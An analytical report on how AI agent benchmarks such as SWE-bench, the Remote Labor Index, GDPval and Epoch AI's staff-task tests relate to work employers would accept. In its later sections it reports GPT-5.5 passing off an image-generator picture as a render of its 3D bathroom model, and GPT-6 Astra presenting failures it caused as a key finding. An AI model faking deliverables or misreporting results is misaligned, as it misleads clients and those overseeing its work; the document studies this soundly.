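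A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, is designed to measure acceptability directly. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes 150 difficult issues on which patches must pass hidden tests and satisfy a maintainer-written rubric that covers style and project conventions as well as correct behaviour. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that even the most capable models struggled with it when it launched in June 2026. Cognition sells a coding agent. A rubric also still fixes in advance what a maintainer would normally decide after seeing the patch.

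### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict, which makes the benchmark score too low. OpenAI looked for such errors in 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of the tasks.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the agent has to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue the agent is given. If the agent solves the problem with a function of any other name, the import fails and the tests never check its code.

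In another 18.8 per cent, the tests check for things the description leaves out. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three faults in a function called `nthroot_mod` at the same time. The benchmark's description covers only one of the faults, but its tests check for all three, so models often fixed the one described and failed.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. That is 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, which is still more than the 5 to 10 per cent Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark flawed.

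OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had been trained on some of the tasks or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. Such memorization raises a benchmark score but does not help with a company's private code. It may have raised METR's acceptance rates too, since a model that has memorized the original fix can produce a patch that maintainers like. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

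METR's 31 failing patches are a small check on the assumption that the tests never reject good code. They covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one (3.7 per cent). METR did not choose the patches at random, and even a random sample of 27 issues would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19 per cent.

This figure is much lower than OpenAI's partly because the two measure different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted issues on which the tests had rejected one. An agent can easily write a bad patch for a task with bad tests, and METR's count leaves out tasks for which every patch was bad. The projects also differ, since the type-hint and SymPy tasks come from projects outside METR's sample.

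Overly strict tests are unlikely to account for the whole gap. If maintainers would accept 3.7 per cent of the patches that fail the tests, the gap in METR's figures would be about 22 points instead of 24. If they would accept 19 per cent, it would still be about 12 points.

### Whether developers save time

An employer also wants to know how much human time an agent saves. METR tested this from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use it, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent. This was surprising because the best models of the time could already solve about half the tasks on SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks the difference between passing tests and satisfying maintainers may partly explain the result.

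That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial were about 18 per cent faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were about 4 per cent faster. Both intervals include zero effect, but METR considers the data unreliable and the estimates probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants also held back tasks for the same reason, and those were probably the tasks where AI helps most.

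METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say by how much. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff, who knew that developers had overestimated the benefit before, claimed the smallest increase in the value of their work.

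### When merging is the target

Using company records avoids the problem of developers who refuse to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposals to merge a set of changes) per engineer within a year.

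The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though some of that increase may have had causes other than AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two alternative methods gave average effects of adopting AI of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They argue that these methods underestimate a benefit that grows with use.

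The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 per cent. Pull requests labelled as written by AI did as well as the others once He and colleagues controlled for author, month and size. These results are far better than those of the agents in METR's study, but developers at the company could choose what to submit and improve it before and during review.

Review had also changed. The number of pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and wrote comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. Automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. He and colleagues point out that a merge is little evidence of quality once review becomes more lenient. An agent could therefore appear to improve on this criterion without writing better code.

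Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes after merging them, so there was at least no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses defects that nobody has noticed yet, and *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) gives reason to worry about those. It examined 30 merged patches in which agents had tried to make software faster. Eight made the software slower at one of the three workload sizes tested, and 14 changed its behaviour in a way that their descriptions did not mention.

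He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for other companies, because the company they studied was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it. Even there, the gain from adopting AI was about 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

### From written code to released software

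Merged code is useful to customers only once someone releases it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured several stages between writing code and releasing it for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone increased commits, the small batches in which developers save their changes, by 180 per cent. The number of projects each developer worked on rose by 50 per cent, and the number of releases rose by only 30 per cent.

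Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing or preparing a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how easily more of one can replace the other, at 0.25, which is low. If both inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here only for illustration, the formula for a stage is

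output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is what arrives from the previous stage and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. If AI raises *A* to 2.8 and people work as before, output rises by 24 per cent. With an unlimited supply of code it would rise by only 26 per cent, because people could not process any more.

If this is right, a better agent may do little to increase a company's releases until the human stages also speed up, and testing the agent alone would not show this. But the extra code may also be less valuable than what developers wrote before. Demirer and colleagues could only judge quality indirectly, and their data leave out software that companies build for internal use.

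Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps has grown in all four since the middle of 2025, though by very different amounts, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. They cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people have not found them yet.

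## Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects such as animated advertisements and bathroom designs. A program can check much software work, which is unusual among kinds of paid work, but a person has to look at each of these projects and decide whether a client would accept it. The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025 and, by the latest reports, 41.3 per cent in November 2026.

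### The projects and the standard

To build the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 experienced freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They discarded more than half of the samples and added some work they had found online, which left 240 projects. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the deliverable the professional handed over. The professionals reported spending a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours on a project. The median price was $200, and the most expensive projects cost more than $10,000.

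In one project, a client wants to see an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is a pointed oval, instead of its rectangular, emerald-cut one. The agent gets a photograph of the ring and a table of its specifications, and must produce a 3D model of the new version and photorealistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, shows several attempts. Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier models did, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and a client would not have accepted the design.

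Three human judges assess each project. Each judge reads the brief, compares the agent's files with the professional's, and passes the agent's work if it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

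The judges agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. When almost all the work fails, judges agree on most of it whatever their standards. Two people who each passed a random 3 per cent of projects would agree on about 94 per cent. The researchers' audit is better evidence. They rechecked every deliverable that the judges had passed, and they found no wrongly rejected work in a random sample of 50 projects. That result is still compatible with a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8 per cent. The early scores could therefore have been several times too low, though only by a few percentage points.

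A skilled human might not score 100 per cent either. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of human-written patches, and a second freelancer's ring might sometimes be judged worse than the first's.

The choice of projects also affects the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires a team or contact with the client, which probably makes the benchmark easier than freelance work in general. They also left out most writing because AI could already do much of it, which makes the benchmark harder. The project files contain everything the agent needs, but in an ordinary job it would also have to gather context, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*. For these reasons, an automation rate of 41.3 per cent does not mean that agents can do 41.3 per cent of remote work.

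### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

Manus, the best agent in October 2025, completed 6 of the 240 projects, and GPT-5 completed 4. Many failures were basic. In about 400 evaluations, 17.6 per cent of the deliverables had corrupt or unusable files, 35.7 per cent were incomplete and 45.6 per cent were of poor quality. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. The few successes were mostly sound effects and other audio work, logos and advertisements, reports, and interactive charts.

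The automation rate gives a small project the same weight as a large one. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, but those projects made up only 1.2 per cent of what the professionals had charged for the whole set ($1,720 of $143,991).

Before the July round, the best rate was 4.2 per cent, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6. In that round, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8. Some reports, including the Center's own newsletter, *AISN #76*, put Fable 5 at 16.1 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure differs because the judges had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6 per cent. The later figure of 15.8 corresponds to 38 of 240, so the judges presumably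 assessed the rest after the government lifted the restrictions.

The November figures are less well documented. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), gives 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8 for GPT-6 Astra, 17.9 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 17.1 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and attributes these figures to the benchmark's leaderboard of 10 November. But Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, attributes the first three to comparisons that Anthropic published when it released Fable 5.2. Both accounts are second-hand. The benchmark's own leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, confirms the earlier rates, but its 23 July version had Fable 5 in first place. If Anthropic ran its own model, it may have used a different scaffold or a larger budget than the July round used.

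Chance cannot explain the rise. Scale Labs does not publish confidence intervals, but if the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95 per cent intervals would be about 1 to 5 per cent for Manus, 12 to 21 for Fable 5 and 35 to 48 for Fable 5.2. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety says the best rate has doubled every three months. Welingelichte Kringen points out that this cannot continue for long. One more doubling would bring the rate to 83 per cent, and another would take it past 100.

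### Better scaffolds and a second agent

The models were not the only thing that improved between October 2025 and July 2026.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | OpenHands, Scale AI's computer-use scaffold, or the agent's own | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with an added tool for operating graphical programs |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Time limit per project | One hour by default in Scale AI's scaffold | 24 hours |
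| Checks before submission | Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to inspect its own work | A second agent reviewed the work |

In July the agents also had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. Fable 5 had a higher spending limit because it costs more to run and the Center wanted most projects to finish within the limit.

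Nobody can say how much of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent came from these changes, because the July results cover only three new models, all in the new set-up. The scaffold can matter even for the same model. In 2025, GPT-5 completed four projects using a command line and two using a desktop with mouse and keyboard, though the difference could easily be chance. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are easier to compare because both ran in Claude Code in the same round.

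A higher spending limit would probably have made little difference in 2025. No agent reached the $30 limit, and the average cost was $2.34 per project. The one-hour limit may have stopped some agents, but others submitted poor work with most of their budget unspent.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work and rarely examine it critically. Its worker-critic loop addresses this problem by having a second agent review the first agent's work as a demanding client would, opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the work with the brief. The first agent then revises its work, and the two repeat this until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The Center reports that the loop improves results and makes additional spending useful, but gives no figure for the improvement.

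Agents may be over-optimistic about their work partly because they tend not to check it carefully, even when they could. Mazeika and colleagues attributed many of the 2025 failures to agents' inability to check their work, especially on buildings, games and websites, which have to be viewed from several angles or tried out. But if a critic that runs on the same model finds faults that the worker missed, the model was able to find them and the worker didn't look carefully enough. The scaffold's critic then adds checks that the agent doesn't make by itself. A company that uses the same model without a critic should expect a lower success rate than the July figures.

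### Comparison with the general index

The November rates can be compared with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index for some models. Fable 5.2 scores about five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the index, but Hinchcliffe notes that their ranges of uncertainty overlap. In Lee's figures, which use Epoch AI's older method, Fable 5.1 is two points below GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that Opus 5.5 is probably a little below GPT-6 Astra too.

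| Model | Automation rate | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 174 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | probably just below GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | about 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | two points below GPT-6 Astra |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. For *n* models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

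where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 have the same order on both measures, so their rank correlation is 1. If Opus 5.5 comes between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 on the index, adding it makes two models swap places. The squared differences then sum to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. If Opus 5.5 is below Fable 5.1 on the index, the correlation is only 0.4.

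These correlations are very weak evidence. Chance alone would produce a correlation of 1 among three models, or of 0.8 or more among four, one time in six. The benchmark's own ranking is also uncertain below first place. The models from second to fifth place completed 51, 50, 43 and 41 projects, and the 95 per cent interval for GPT-6 Astra's completion rate, about 16 to 26 per cent, includes the rates of the other three. The Artificial Analysis index does not separate the models much better. In a version of its results that the newsletter The Code reproduced, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tie at 53, and Fable 5 has 50.

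Fable 5.2 clearly did best, completing 48 more projects than the runner-up. It also ranks first on Epoch AI's index, but its five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra seems small for a model with twice the success rate. This is partly because equal gains on the index need not produce equal gains in success rate. GPT-5, at 150 on the index, completed 1.7 per cent of the projects in 2025. A straight line through GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra gives about 26 per cent for a model at 174. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, of the kind the index assumes for benchmark scores, gives about 35 per cent, because it gets steeper as it approaches 50 per cent.

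The S-shaped curve therefore accounts for most of the jump, but this calculation was made afterwards from two points. GPT-5 also ran in the weaker set-up of 2025. If some of the improvement since then came from scaffolds and budgets, the curve is too steep, and Fable 5.2 did even better than its index value would predict. GPT-6.2 Astra would be a good test, because it has since matched Fable 5.2 on the index. If it completed about 41 per cent of the projects in the same set-up, that would support the index as a predictor, whereas if it completed about 21 per cent, Fable 5.2 would seem to have some advantage at this work that the index misses.

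### Why a time horizon does not fit

A time horizon makes sense only if an agent's success rate falls as tasks take humans longer. In the Center for AI Safety's July results, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours reported by the professionals increased. Fable 5's success rate is flat at 16 per cent and never crosses 50 per cent, so it has no time horizon on this benchmark.

The Center's explanation is that when the work is so varied, the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for agents. A skilled professional can transcribe music or playtest a game fairly quickly, but the models could do neither. Current models can also finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that can take a person hours. METR's time horizons are based mostly on software tasks, where tasks that take people longer are usually harder for agents too.

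Length may still matter within each kind of work. Suppose an agent completes 40 per cent of short coding projects and 30 per cent of long ones, but only 10 per cent of short music projects and 5 per cent of long ones. If a quarter of the short projects and half of the long ones are coding, and the rest are music, the agent completes 17.5 per cent of both short and long projects overall, even though its success falls with length in each kind of work. The Center combined all kinds of project in its analysis, so its result does not rule this out.

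The data are also limited. GPT-5.5 completed only 15 projects, so each length group has only a few successes. The human times come from one professional per project, who may have been unusually fast or slow, and such errors tend to hide a real decline in success as projects get longer. The finding is good evidence against applying one time horizon to all freelance work, but weaker evidence that an architect, for example, can ignore a project's size when deciding whether to give it to an agent.

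### A faked render and an AI judge

In another project, the client supplies an official plan of a property, photographs of the site and measurements. The agent must draw a clean floor plan with dimensions, suggest furniture layouts and produce photorealistic images, called renders, of a redesigned bathroom. A render normally comes from a 3D model, so that it shows the room as designed.

In one example of a shortcut, GPT-5.5 submitted a 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive image that it had made with an image generator, not from the model. The 3D model had no surface textures, and its shapes were malformed. Only someone who opened the 3D file and inspected the geometry could discover that the two did not match. A client who planned building work from the image would have had no usable design.

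Checks like this make human judging slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its judges with an AI agent. The agent inspected both deliverables in the appropriate programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned it on four older systems: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human judges had passed 3.3 per cent of these systems' work. The researchers set a single threshold so that the AI judge passed about the same share, then applied that threshold to two newer models.

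| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| The four older systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The researchers chose the threshold to produce the close match on the older systems, so that match is not evidence of accuracy. On the newer models, the AI judge overstated GPT-5.5's success by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3. If it assessed all 240 projects, it passed 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables while the human judges passed 15, so at least 28 of its 43 passes (65 per cent) were wrong by the human standard. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar errors.

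The AI judge still ranked the models much as the human judges did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It correctly placed both new models far above the older ones. But the older models' rates are so close together that their order means little, and the AI judge barely separated GPT-5.5 from Opus 4.8. The Center considers the AI judge useful for tracking relative progress but unsuitable for measuring how much work agents can do.

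The Center thinks the AI judge fails because it has the same weaknesses as the agents it assesses. To judge a 3D design properly, it has to operate 3D software, and agents are still bad at that. This may also explain why tuning the judge on older systems did not help. A corrupt file or a video that stops after eight seconds is easy to reject. As models improve, more of their failures are like GPT-5.5's bathroom, where the fault is in a file the judge has trouble inspecting. The threshold that worked for obvious failures then accepts too many of these.

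Automated grading is also difficult outside freelance projects. OpenAI found that its automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. The critic in the worker-critic loop has to inspect the same kinds of files as the AI judge, so it may also accept work too soon. GPT-5.5's faked render was still in the final deliverable after the critic's review.

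## Epoch AI's test of agents on its own staff's work

In October and November 2026, Epoch AI tested agents on work that its own staff do regularly. The conditions were closer to an employee's than to a freelancer's. A freelancer receives a brief and the files the project needs, whereas an employee usually has to find some of that material and produce work that colleagues can use. The best agents met about two thirds of the requirements in October, and no agent in either round reliably reached the standard Epoch expects of a person.

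### The tasks and the standard

The tests grew out of a smaller trial. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that people had done at Epoch, mostly from his own work, and gave them to the best agents of the time. He deliberately chose tasks that needed long planning, creativity and taste. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

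The October round was broader, with six models attempting 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October 2026). Each agent had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

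Epoch scored the work against rubrics, which list the requirements a human employee's work would have to meet. An agent's score is the share of requirements it met, averaged over the tasks. A score of 100 per cent on a task means that Epoch would be content to automate it, which is in effect the employee standard. Epoch AI's *Researcher, Evaluations*, a job advertisement for an effort of this kind, assigns one researcher to choose the tasks, design the rubrics and assess the results, so the scores depend heavily on the judgement of a few people.

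The Remote Labor Index dropped checklists because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Epoch's rubrics could have the same problem, but its staff probably know what they want from their own charts better than a hired judge knows what a client wanted from a bathroom design.

### Why 65 per cent is a failing score

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65 per cent each. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the score does not mean the work is 65 per cent of the way to automation, because the agents may have met the easier requirements. For example, agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled with the harder job of turning them into runnable experiments.

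An agent can also score well on average without producing usable work. If a task has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one independently with probability *p*, the probability that it meets them all is *p*²⁰.

| Requirements met on average | Tasks with all 20 met |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 1 in 5,500 |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements are not independent. An agent that understands a task will tend to meet many of them together, so complete successes should be more common than the table suggests. But the table shows how an agent could improve from 65 to 90 per cent and still finish few tasks, then finish most of them after a much smaller improvement.

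AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, shows the same gap in real results. It gives agents projects that would take a person weeks, with thousands of source files such as emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3 per cent of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

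Hong and colleagues accept that work can be useful even if it fails the standard. But they point out that someone has to find and fix each mistake, so the saving depends on how easy the mistakes are to find.

### Errors that made the work unusable

One mistake by GPT-6 Astra would have been hard to find. Its task was to run a pilot experiment on other language models. It set a limit on how many tokens, or small units of text, the models could use to reason and answer. The limit was so low that 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

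If a model that would have answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly lost 22 per cent of its runs at random, the error would lower its measured accuracy to about 62 per cent. But the losses are unlikely to be random. They would fall mostly on hard questions and on models that reason at length, so the experiment could rank the models in the wrong order. A report based on it could still earn credit on a rubric for good writing and working code, even though its main conclusion would be wrong.

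Fable 5.1's mistake in graphic design was easier to see. It had many examples of Epoch's style, but it crammed so much information into one graphic that it obscured the point. An Epoch designer given the same task produced a simple, clean chart.

The agents generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the clearly defined work.

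Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks keeps a test useful but makes progress look slower. If the chart task had stayed in with a score of 100, an average of 65 on the other eleven tasks would have become 68. An employer should therefore look at which tasks agents have taken over as well as at the average.

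### The index and the November round

On Epoch's general index in October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and Fable 5.1 scored 166, but they scored about the same on Epoch's own tasks. This is weak evidence against the index, because 11 tasks are too few to reveal small differences. Suppose the gap between two agents' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average gap over 11 tasks then has a standard error of 20/√11, or about 6 points, so if two agents tie, the true difference could still be up to about 13 points either way.

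In November, none of the six models that Hong tested met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the general index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the report to 17 November. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra for office work on the same day, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI claimed that, with partial credit counted, Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments.

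The two results are compatible, since an agent can earn more partial credit than its rivals without finishing work that an employer would accept. Agents could also have been improving despite the November verdict, because one that rose from meeting 65 per cent of the requirements to 90 per cent would still have missed the standard. The index identified strong candidates, but its record scores did not imply that any of them could do the work unaided.

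In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted, a weakness that would matter for Epoch's open-ended tasks. He bases this on his own impressions and other users' mostly negative reactions, so it is only a possible explanation for the November result.

### GDPval and its graders

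Agents score much better on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office and professional work. It covers 44 occupations that involve a lot of digital work, chosen from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, and about five people contributed to each task on average. A task takes a professional about seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a customer's quote using a price list and standards from the World Health Organization.

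The best GDPval result that Brand and Burnham reported in February 2026 was from GPT-5.2 Pro, which won or tied against professionals 74 per cent of the time. OpenAI has since made an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. An employer cannot work out from the gain alone what share of the work was good enough.

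Experts often disagree about which product is better. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a second-hand account of criticisms by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time on a subset of the tasks. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts about 66 per cent of the time.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often each judge is wrong. Assume that one product is really better, that there are no ties, and that mistakes are random. If an expert is wrong with probability *e*, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

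(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.71

This gives an *e* of about 18 per cent. If the grader is wrong with probability *g*, it agrees with an expert at a rate of

(1 − *e*)(1 − *g*) + *e* × *g* = 0.66

and *g* comes to about 25 per cent. Such a grader would give a model that truly wins 80 per cent of comparisons a score of 65, and one that wins 70 per cent a score of 60. The order survives, but the gap is half as large and both scores are too low.

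A real grader's mistakes may not be random, however. If it favors polished documents, adding tasks will not remove the error, and an agent that learns to produce them can rise in the ranking without doing better work. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index erred in one direction, greatly overstating success. Even human experts may judge by appearance, and Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how OpenAI gets its expert graders to think like a paying customer.

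Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, on the 220 public tasks. When Brand and Burnham described it in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro compared the models' products in pairs, with no human product among them. The result is an Elo rating, a scale first used for chess, on which the expected share of wins for model A against model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R* is each model's rating. A lead of 100 points corresponds to about 64 per cent of wins. Since only differences enter the formula, the ratings cannot show whether any model matches a professional.

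Zhu's study took its GDPval scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The factors that accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in those scores therefore predicted how models compare with each other, probably as judged by an AI, rather than how often experts prefer an agent's work to a person's.

### What a full brief leaves out

GDPval and Epoch's tests differ most in how the agent gets its information.

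| Part of the job | GDPval | Epoch's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the task | Experts write it for the benchmark | Staff do it regularly |
| Finding context | The brief and its files supply the internal information | The agent looks for it, with a new employee's access |
| Asking questions | No | No |
| Revising after feedback | No | No |
| Standard | Work as good as a professional's, or better | Every requirement for an employee's work |

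More than half of GDPval's tasks need research on the web, but the agent never has to search a company's own files or work out which of several documents is current. The tasks also don't depend on any company's policies, processes or strategy. Brand and Burnham argue that agents could therefore score very highly on such benchmarks without being able to replace whole jobs. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning them, delegating them and checking the results, much as programmers already do with coding agents.

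The argument is right that a test cannot show an ability it never requires, but leaving something out of a test can also make an agent look worse. A person can ask questions about an unclear assignment and revise a first draft that misses the point after getting comments. Epoch allowed neither, so one round of comments might have made some of the failed work acceptable. Comments would help most with visible faults like Fable 5.1's crowded graphic. They would help less with the faulty experiment, because a reviewer would first have to notice that the token limit had caused the finding.

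Agents score low on newer tests that require them to find context, such as AA-Briefcase and SemiAnalysis's GDPx. GDPx gives agents up to eight hours in a simulated workplace, and one finance exercise requires them to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Under30CEO reports that the best overall score was 12 per cent and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. On AA-Briefcase, according to The Decoder, weaker models overlook whole files, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details they could find only by combining several sources.

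This supports Brand and Burnham, but it does not show how much difficulty searching for context adds, because these tests also use harder tasks and stricter scoring than GDPval. Researchers could measure that directly by giving the same agents the same tasks twice, once with a full brief and once with the information scattered through a company's files.

### Which occupations benchmarks cover

A benchmark can also misrepresent work by leaving out whole kinds of it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, against O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. A language model matched each of about 10,000 sampled tasks to the occupations and skills it involved. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and agreement among them and the model was about 90 per cent.

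Wang and colleagues found that benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6 per cent of US workers. Other fields where work is also largely digital receive little attention.

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

They attribute this to developers' preference for tasks that are easy to state and check. Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly, concentrating on getting information and working with computers and largely leaving out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

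GDPval has the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks, with 11 of the database's 23 occupational groups (47.8 per cent) and 24 of its 41 skills (58.5 per cent). SWE-bench covers 13.0 per cent of the groups and 17.1 per cent of the skills. But a single task can be enough to cover a group, so these figures measure breadth and give little idea of how well a benchmark represents each occupation.

O\*NET's task descriptions are also too broad to track the automation of AI research, according to Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. Planning an experiment from complete instructions and planning one from a vague idea could fall under the same heading, although Epoch's results suggest the second is much harder for agents. GDPval's wide coverage therefore doesn't answer Brand and Burnham's objection, which concerns how people work within an occupation.

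### Whether one organisation's results generalise

Results from 11 tasks at one small research organisation may be a poor guide to how agents would perform at an accounting firm or a hospital. A company without Epoch's particular house style might have published Fable 5.1's graphic. The same few people may choose the tasks, write the requirements and judge the work, so one person's strict requirements could lower every agent's score. Epoch's staff might also miss some requirements on their first attempt, just as human patches did not always satisfy the maintainers in METR's study.

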